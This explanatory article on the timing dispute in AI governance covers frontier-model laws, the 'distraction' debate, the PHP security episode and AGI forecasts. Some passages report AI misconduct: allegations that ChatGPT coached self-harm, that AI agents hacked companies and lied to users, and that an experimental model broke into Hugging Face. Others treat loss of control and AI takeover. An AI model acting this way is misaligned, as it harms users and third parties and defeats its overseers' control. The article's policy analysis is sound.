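# Whether Powerful AI Is a Present Governance Challenge or a Future Problem

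## The dispute, its terms and the situation in late 2026

AI governance covers the laws, public bodies and voluntary rules through which societies try to direct how companies build and use artificial intelligence. One of its longest-running disputes is about timing. Many people who study AI agree that it may cause a catastrophe or transform the economy, but they disagree about whether governments should act on this now or wait until the technology, or the evidence about it, is further along. "Powerful AI" in this dispute usually means systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work, although some writers use it for any system capable of very large harm. A system could meet one definition years before the other, since a model might be able to help attack a power grid before it could run a law firm.

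The argument predates today's models. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter whose signatories asked for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, but not for legislation. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, signatories of another of its letters asked developers to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if developers refused. That May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden then ordered developers to run safety evaluations before release and share the findings with the government, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025 (The Next Web, *Trump wants to stop states from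 regulating AI*, 2026). The calls of 2026 came from a wider group. On 13 July more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now", and later that month more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

### Terms and current capabilities

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering medical questions and drafting contracts. The developers in this dispute are the companies and laboratories that train frontier models. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from its design, so lawmakers often define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. New York's statute sets the threshold at more than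 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

An AI agent is a system in which a model pursues a goal over many steps. The model picks an action, such as running a program or opening a web page. Software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next action, with little or no human involvement. Agents matter to the timing dispute because they can do harm by themselves, whereas a model that only answers questions needs a person to act on the answer.

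A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something, usually something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a computer network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Developers run most of these tests, and some governments and independent groups run their own. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure doesn't prove that it lacks it, since testers with better instructions or tools might have got more out of the same model. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

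AI capabilities in December 2026 are far beyond those that prompted the letters of 2023. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how a model working with one researcher found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Part of the dispute is whether such abilities already amount to powerful AI.

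### A ladder of responses

An institutional response is anything that governments or other public bodies do about AI. Responses differ enormously in how much is lost if the danger turns out to be small, and it helps to rank them by that loss, starting with the smallest.

Monitoring is the least demanding measure. Officials follow what models can do, record accidents and give people somewhere to report them. If powerful AI never arrives, this will have cost the public some salaries. The EU's AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models.

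Building public expertise costs more, because a state has to compete with developers for staff and buy computing power for them. The sums so far are modest. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. New York is putting $55 million into a research centre at its Binghamton campus, where it plans to bring together more than 80 researchers to evaluate advanced systems independently, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

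Disclosure duties shift the burden to developers, who must publish their safety frameworks, describe their models and report serious incidents. Some people who are otherwise wary of regulation support these duties. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, John Bailey considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

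Mandatory testing goes further, since a model's release may then depend on someone outside the company. In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed an AI Risk Evaluation Act that would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment (Knapp, 2026, *Congress needs an AI framework now*). *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) summarises proposals from the heads of leading developers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed third-party tests for every model above a compute threshold, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with legal authority to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body that would receive models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later by obligation. Either scheme would take up developers' time on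 every model. Both also need skilled testers, so a government that had not built up its own expertise would have trouble running or supervising the tests.

Speed limits restrain AI development as a whole, including models that haven't failed any test. Pacing slows frontier development, while a pause stops it for a time. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a campaign called Team Human that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. A speed limit that proves unnecessary still delays AI's benefits, and a country that slows down alone may also lose ground to its rivals.

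Bans are the most burdensome measures, though the burden depends on what they forbid. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine practices that EU law prohibits, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. These prohibitions apply to uses of AI, not to the training of frontier models. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would go much further. According to *US AI Policy Whiplash* (Nair, 2026), it would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning systems that match or exceed human cognition across broad domains or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. When announced, the bill had no number or list of cosponsors.

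People who say that governments must "act now" often don't specify which measure they want. "We Must Act Now" calls for incentives, guardrails and institutions, but Görgen objects that it assigns no specific obligation to anyone. This omission can make opponents look like allies, and allies look like opponents. An economist might expect powerful AI in 2045 and want the government to hire evaluators this year, while an engineer might expect it in 2029 but oppose any licence for releasing a model until one has done serious damage. If a pollster asked them whether powerful AI is a present problem for government, the economist may well say yes and the engineer no, even though the engineer expects it sooner. They disagree mostly about what to do, and forecasts would not settle that.

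### The rules in force

As of early December 2026, binding rules on frontier models apply in the European Union and California. New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The United States has no such federal statute.

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. Those risks include loss of human control, harmful manipulation and threats to cybersecurity, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model for evaluation, require safeguards, fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, as the European Commission explains in *The Commissions'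 enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers only when these are not enough. Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report incidents, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is similar but adds a registration duty and a standing supervisory office. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within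 72 hours, but the state's public records law will not cover those reports, according to Bot Mutiny.

The New York statute also defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company exactly at the revenue threshold, the EU's 3% would come to $15 million, and the gap widens as revenue grows. Illinois has passed a comparable law that takes effect in 2027.

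The federal measures are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 set up classified benchmarks under the National Security Agency and a window for government review before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation. The order disclaims any authority to create licensing or permit requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary. As of 4 November, no public law of the current Congress contained general rules for private AI systems, according to 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, a report in Chinese on the Taiwanese site Yam News.

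The best-known AI bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which would require model documentation, independent audits and incident reports, with stricter requirements for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The administration has meanwhile tried to limit state regulation. A December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but according to The Next Web, the order does not itself invalidate any of them.

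### Four positions

Some people want governments to deal first with harms that AI is already causing, and object to regulators spending their attention on distant catastrophes. They include the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini and the writers Safiya Umoja Noble and Cathy O'Neil. *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, calls this camp the "reformers" and lists its concerns: policing and court systems that disproportionately punish people of colour, software that marks down résumés it classifies as female, and traumatic, low-paid work for the contractors behind the models. Members of this camp can be quite high on the ladder, since they may favour outright bans on particular uses.

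Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, are the best-known advocates of acting now against catastrophic risk. They worry about dangers such as weapons built with a model's help and the loss of human control over AI systems. People in this camp agree that action is urgent, but their proposals range across the upper half of the ladder. Knapp, of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, wants Congress to pass a federal oversight framework immediately and leave the dispute over state laws for later. Team Human wants a slowdown, and Sanders and Casar want a ban.

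A third group expects AI to change society deeply, but only as fast as people and organisations can absorb it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but to take years to spread from the laboratory into ordinary use, a process called diffusion. They want governments to use those years to reform institutions and build resilience. Resilience here means the ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source, for example by keeping software patched and hospitals with spare capacity. Their programme is also urgent, but most of it concerns institutions other than AI developers.

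Others would wait until somebody has demonstrated the danger. According to Schneier and Sanders, the roboticist Rodney Brooks holds that existential risks from AI will not arrive suddenly and that people will see them coming in time to change course. David Sacks, who was the White House's lead adviser on AI until March 2026, emphasizes the burden that early rules place on innovators, especially when each of the fifty states writes its own. Few in this camp want AI to be exempt from the law, and existing law on fraud, negligence and defective products already applies to it. Some would also accept a modest statute. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees an opportunity for light-touch federal rules, partly because any bill from the Congress that sits from January 2027 will have to survive a presidential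 veto.

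## Present harms, future harms and whether one crowds out the other

A danger from AI has at least three dates, which the dispute over "present" and "future" problems tends to conflate. The arrival date is when the capability first exists, the harm date is when somebody gets hurt, and the due date is the last day an institution can start preparing a response and still have it working in time.

The due date for starting work on a measure is the harm date minus the lead time, which is how long the measure takes to prepare and get working. Suppose an attack of some kind would first do serious damage in 2032, and a testing agency takes four years to set up. Work on the agency has to start by 2028, even if no model can carry out the attack until 2031. Lead times differ, so work on a hotline for reporting accidents, which might take six months, could start much later.

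Pension funds show how a future harm can be a present problem. A fund may face a $100 million shortfall in 25 years even though no pensioner has lost anything yet. If the fund earns 4% a year, its trustees can close the gap with about $37.5 million today, but they will need about $67.6 million if they wait fifteen years. Similarly, much of the carbon dioxide that a power station emits this year will still be in the air a century from now, so some of the damage in 2080 depends on what governments allow today.

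These comparisons are limited because an actuary can calculate a pension deficit and a physicist can estimate warming, whereas the size and date of the worst AI harms are in dispute. It is a mistake to argue that a government can ignore a catastrophe because it lies in the future, but it is reasonable to argue that the worst harms are still years off or that nobody yet knows what to prepare.

One argument in the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause is only about timing. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. The signatories quoted this, agreed and replied, "That point is now" (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023).

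### Near-term and long-term

Researchers had been arguing over similar terms for years before that letter. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, described two factions, "presentists" who wanted attention for existing AI and "futurists" who wanted it for radically transformative AI. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the usual labels for these factions, near-term and long-term, combine several different things. For example, one guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by time, as those society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by how advanced the AI would have to be.

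Prunkl and Whittlestone separate the near-term/long-term distinction into four dimensions, each a matter of degree. Capabilities concerns whether the AI in question exists now or would be much more advanced. Impacts concerns whether the effects on society are immediate or distant. The other two describe why people choose a problem. Certainty is how well anyone understands it, and extremity is how large the damage could be. These two reasons often conflict because the largest possible harms tend to be the most speculative. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this conflict causes much of the disagreement between the factions.

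Separating AI's capabilities from its impacts draws attention to a neglected kind of problem, in which existing AI has effects that last for decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether current algorithms could make inequality irreversible by perpetuating injustices, and whether applications that rely on large amounts of data are changing what people expect of privacy. Calling such effects "near-term" obscures how long they last, while calling them "long-term" suggests that only a superintelligence could cause them.

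The analysis also explains some arguments in which the two sides addressed different questions. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning of an existential threat by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed that superintelligence was imminent. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible yet. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng made the feasibility objection more directly by comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

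None of the four dimensions is the date by which someone must act. Prunkl and Whittlestone were writing for researchers choosing what to study, who mostly risk their own time if they take up a topic ten years early. A legislature that acts ten years early binds other people, and one that acts late may not get a second chance, so governments also need that date. Some disagreement would remain even then, because someone who believes that society owes most to the worst off, or to people already alive, could accept all the futurists' dates and still put today's harms first.

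### Three hard cases

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws that could let attackers run code on other people's servers. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer had noticed the first signs of one flaw two years earlier, while repairing a fault found by outside auditors. Nobody could show how an attacker would use it, and bugs with clear effects took priority. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had unwelcome side effects. Because the team decided by consensus, the work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the fix became the foundation's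 top priority.

Calif developed its attacks with the help of AI, so this capability had arrived by August at the latest. The harm is harder to date. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had counted millions of attempted attacks and that banks in Japan had gone offline, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no attempt succeed by 22 October. The first successful attacks became public a week later. Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six. Another firm, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign that had broken into servers affiliated with the US government. So the flaws did some harm, but the mass break-ins that many had feared did not come.

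The date by which the maintainers needed to start on the fix can be estimated only in hindsight. At full effort, the fix took 71 days, from 11 August to 21 October. Amazon saw attempts to exploit the flaws as early as 17 October (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). To have a public fix ready by then, the maintainers would have had to start working at full effort by about 7 August, four days before they had a working attack. The foundation calls the delay since 2024 "a structural failure" and blames its own decision process and lack of resources.

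People who favour early action can read the episode as a disaster that preparation prevented, and sceptics can read it as a false alarm. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked in December whether the security industry had overreacted. Both readings have some merit. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits the maintainers with getting fixes to the largest web hosts before the public announcement, but also credits luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Luck must have played a real part, because many servers were still unpatched at the end of October and attackers had not taken them over en masse. The danger continued into November, when the maintainers patched seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October fix, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

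The lawsuits over chatbots seem to be the clearest case of a present harm. In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). OpenAI answers that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

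If the allegations are true, the capability already exists, people have already been harmed and action is overdue. The parties disagree about what happened and who is responsible, and a forecast of AI progress wouldn't help a judge decide either question. The states are suing under existing consumer protection laws, so they didn't need a new statute. But the harms may be less current than they appear, because all the allegations may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The watchdog group Common Sense Media says some of those protections don't work as intended. Even so, a court could rule on a version of the product that has since been changed.

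State attorneys general have been pursuing both present harms and the risks of more advanced AI. Their suits cite harm to children as well as AI agents that hacked into other companies and lied to users, and Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". After one of OpenAI's experimental models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, fifteen states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

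People dispute both when AI-driven AI research will arrive and what harm it would do. The fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Models already write code and run experiments for developers, but researchers disagree about whether this is the start of such a loop or only a better set of tools. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) criticises two widely read warnings, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for relying on a chain of three claims: AI improves itself explosively, this produces a superintelligence, and the superintelligence's goals are lethally different from ours. Someone who rejects any of these claims has a reason to doubt the predicted catastrophe.

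When a response must be ready depends heavily on how fast such a loop would run, and forecasts conflict. If it took months, the harm could follow the capability sooner than any legislature could respond, so the response would have to be ready before the capability existed. If experiments and chip supply held it to the pace of ordinary research, governments could still have years to respond after it began. The AI company employees who asked in July for tools to pace automated development were asking for preparation before the capability exists. Even if they are wrong about the speed, they could be right that the tools take a long time to build.

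### The distraction argument

Some critics think that talk of AI catastrophe is itself harmful. They argue that the public and its representatives have limited attention, that such talk takes up a large part of it, and that people whom AI harms today get less protection as a result.

Its best-known statement came three days after the pause letter, from four researchers whose work the letter's signatories had cited. Their 2021 paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", was about the dangers of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, objected that the signatories had ignored the actual harms of deployed systems. They listed worker exploitation and data theft, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the conversation to include migrants facing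 automated border controls and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI models. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." In an editorial that year, the journal *Nature* also urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday.

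Gebru and colleagues wanted governments to act now, with rules that would force companies to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and would make them answerable for what their products put out. They also argued that describing models as "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the builders to the artefact, an objection that doesn't depend on attention being limited. A legislator who pictures a mind slipping out of control might look for ways to contain it and forget to make the company liable. This is a fair warning about language, but it is a weaker objection to the frontier laws since passed in California and New York, which put their duties on developers.

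The chain from talk of catastrophe to neglect of present harms has several places where it might break. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through them. One version of the argument has warnings of catastrophe feeding hype and investment, which then draw attention away from today's harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT made people excited about generative AI, money followed, and the pace of development then made more people worry about catastrophe. Even if the warnings did feed the hype, more hype need not mean less concern about current harms. Companies that sell AI have their own reasons to worry about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. (Whether developers use warnings as marketing is a separate question about their honesty.)

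### Testing the argument on the public

The most direct test of the argument's second step is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various dangers. If worry about catastrophe drives out other worries, those who read the headlines about catastrophic risk should have become less concerned about problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

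The doomsday headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not change concern about immediate harms, which participants were already more worried about. A large drop would very likely have shown up in a sample of this size, so the result is good evidence against one frightening story about the future making people stop caring about the present. It is weaker evidence against a small effect that accumulates over years of coverage.

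Other research also casts doubt on the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, whereas concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of catastrophe isn't very good at capturing attention in the first place. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, arguing that the distraction claim should be presumed false because one worry about AI usually increases others.

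But legislative time is more limited than public concern. A survey participant can worry about both biased software and engineered pandemics without worrying less about either, but a committee that uses its only free afternoon to discuss pandemics has no time left for biased software. Time on the House floor is also scarce, as shown by the AI bills that stalled on their way there this year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The paper discusses that result alongside the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

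Evidence about institutions is thinner and mixed. New York's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover a program that wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants, and a proponent of the distraction argument could fairly ask what else the legislature might have done with the time it spent on catastrophic risk. The EU, by contrast, put its ban on social scoring and its duties for the most advanced models in the same statute. Neither example settles the question, because nobody can observe what these legislatures would have passed if no one had mentioned extinction. A better test would be to track hearings, budgets and enforcement cases across many governments over time, and check whether those that took up catastrophic risk then did less about discrimination or fraud.

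### The reverse charge

People who worry about catastrophe make the opposite complaint, that attention to today's harms crowds out preparation. A parent whose child has died can sue, testify and vote, but the people who would die in an attack in 2032 have no lawyers or lobbyists because they don't know they would be the victims. On this view, politics already strongly favours the present, and warnings about the future only slightly offset this.

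The PHP flaw is a small documented example of crowding out. In 2024 the maintainers suspected a very serious problem but could not demonstrate it, and they put concrete problems with clear effects first. The pressure has grown since AI tools made it easier to look for flaws. From July to mid-October 2026 the security team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Handling that many reports can take up the time of specialists who would otherwise work on a deeper fault.

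The choice in 2024 looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. A team that tried to fix every theoretical flaw would leave known ones unfixed, and most theoretical flaws never cause harm. The maintainers' clearer failure was having no way to choose between several possible fixes.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, offers a rule for such choices: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is as bad on average as a thousand certain deaths. The paper also argues for caring about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses catastrophe as speculative, but it doesn't tell a government how to divide a budget. That also depends on how much harm the next dollar would prevent, and Ng doubted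 that money spent early on advanced AI would prevent any.

Both charges are most plausible where the two kinds of work need the same scarce resource, such as legislative floor time or skilled evaluators. They are less plausible where the work needs different people. Discrimination cases need civil rights lawyers, while testing whether a model can help with pathogens needs virologists, so the two compete for money but not for staff. A government worried about crowding out can also expand some of the shared resources, for example by hiring more evaluators, though it can't add many days to the legislative year.

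### Common ground

Several writers have argued that present and future harms need not compete for attention. In a 2019 article, "Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI", Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described two seemingly separate communities and called the division a mistake because the two sets of problems are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes that existing AI might contribute to a catastrophe by making other dangers worse. If recommendation algorithms weakened trust in public health agencies, for instance, a later pandemic could kill more people. On this account, reducing a present harm also helps prepare for the future. The paper doesn't estimate how likely any of these effects are, and without such estimates a government can't tell whether to prefer reducing present harms to working on the catastrophe directly.

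Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested in 2021 that the two communities could cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons without trying to resolve them. The dispute over the pause letter included such an agreement. Gebru and colleagues accepted the letter's call for systems that would help people tell synthetic media from real, and noted that they had proposed the same thing in 2021.

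Disclosure rules are a likely subject for more such agreements, since a lawyer studying bias and an engineer studying loss of control both need to know how a company built and tested its model. But they may want different information, and about different models. New York's threshold for training computation covers the systems that worry the engineer. The lawyer would also want the rules to cover software that rejects job applicants or flags families for benefit fraud, which may need only a tiny fraction of that computation.

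## When powerful AI arrives and when its effects do

A prediction about when AI will transform or damage society combines an assumption about when powerful AI will arrive with one about how long its effects will take to follow. Suppose one economist expects powerful AI in 2030 but thinks firms will need fifteen years to reorganise around it, while another expects it in 2040 with a lag of two years. The first expects powerful AI ten years earlier than the second, but expects its large effects three years later, in 2045 rather than 2042.

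*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the forecasts for RAND, a US policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it. The paper separates three stages: the capability exists somewhere, people use it in ordinary products and workflows, and it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. AI researchers usually forecast the first stage and economists the last. A researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

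### Current forecasts

Most forecasters give a median, the date by which they think powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving. The table combines figures from the RAND review with three other sources. Lee (2026), writing in Korean, compares several groups' predictions in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explains why he changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

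| Forecaster | Forecast made | What would have to exist | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in a large survey | 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| The same researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |
| Models based on computing power | 2025 | Roughly human-level AI | About 2030 |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site | Early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria, a lower bar than many definitions | Median about 2033 |
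| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost | Median 2050 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
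| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Some people expect even faster progress. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows development, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

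Definitions account for part of the spread. In the 2023 survey, the same group of researchers gave median dates 69 years apart depending on the definition. Sarma and colleagues think the later date includes time for deployment, but they also cite the gap as evidence that answers depend strongly on wording. Some forecasts have no definition. As Lee points out, the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without saying what would count as AGI, so the prediction will be hard to score next year.

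Forecasts also go out of date. The 2023 survey is three years old, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. Forecasts have mostly moved earlier. The researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task went from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and the Metaculus median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033.

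### How forecasters reach a date

Survey researchers ask experts for a probability or a date and report the median answer. The experts know the technology, but nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. In one small dataset of past predictions, forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the prediction.

Forecasting sites reward people for accuracy, and their users react quickly to news. But their questions must eventually be resolvable, so they tend to ask about narrow, easier targets. This probably makes their forecast dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. Forecasters who do well on next year's elections may also have no special skill at predicting an unprecedented event decades away.

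Forecasts based on computing power start from an anchor, usually an estimate of the human brain's computation. The forecaster estimates the computation needed to train a system of similar ability, then projects chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to find the year when a developer could afford it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model gave a median of around 2050. Efficiency and spending then grew faster than Cotra had assumed, and newer figures bring the result to around 2030. The method's assumptions are easy to inspect, but a poor anchor would still produce a precise-looking date.

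Other forecasters extend trends in measured performance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how much such forecasts depend on the choice of curve. It fitted eight curves to early results on four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one two to three times steeper for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well. A straight line and a curve that shoots up to infinity can both fit the past two years of data but imply very different dates for AGI.

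All three measures that sped up consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer. Developers can train models intensively on such problems by rewarding correct answers. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check, such as negotiation.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave AI no more than a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it at least 81%. AI solved one the year after the survey. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, but AI experts underestimated it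 too. This is a reason to make the later dates in the table earlier, but not to adopt the earliest ones, because a forecaster who was wrong about mathematics could still be right about how long it takes to automate a law firm.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

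Mathematics was a major reason. Models have solved famous problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence they can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI research depends less on these abilities. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, whereas AI developers mostly want to know whether a new training method works, and they can find out by running it. If AI automates such research, Patel expects as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

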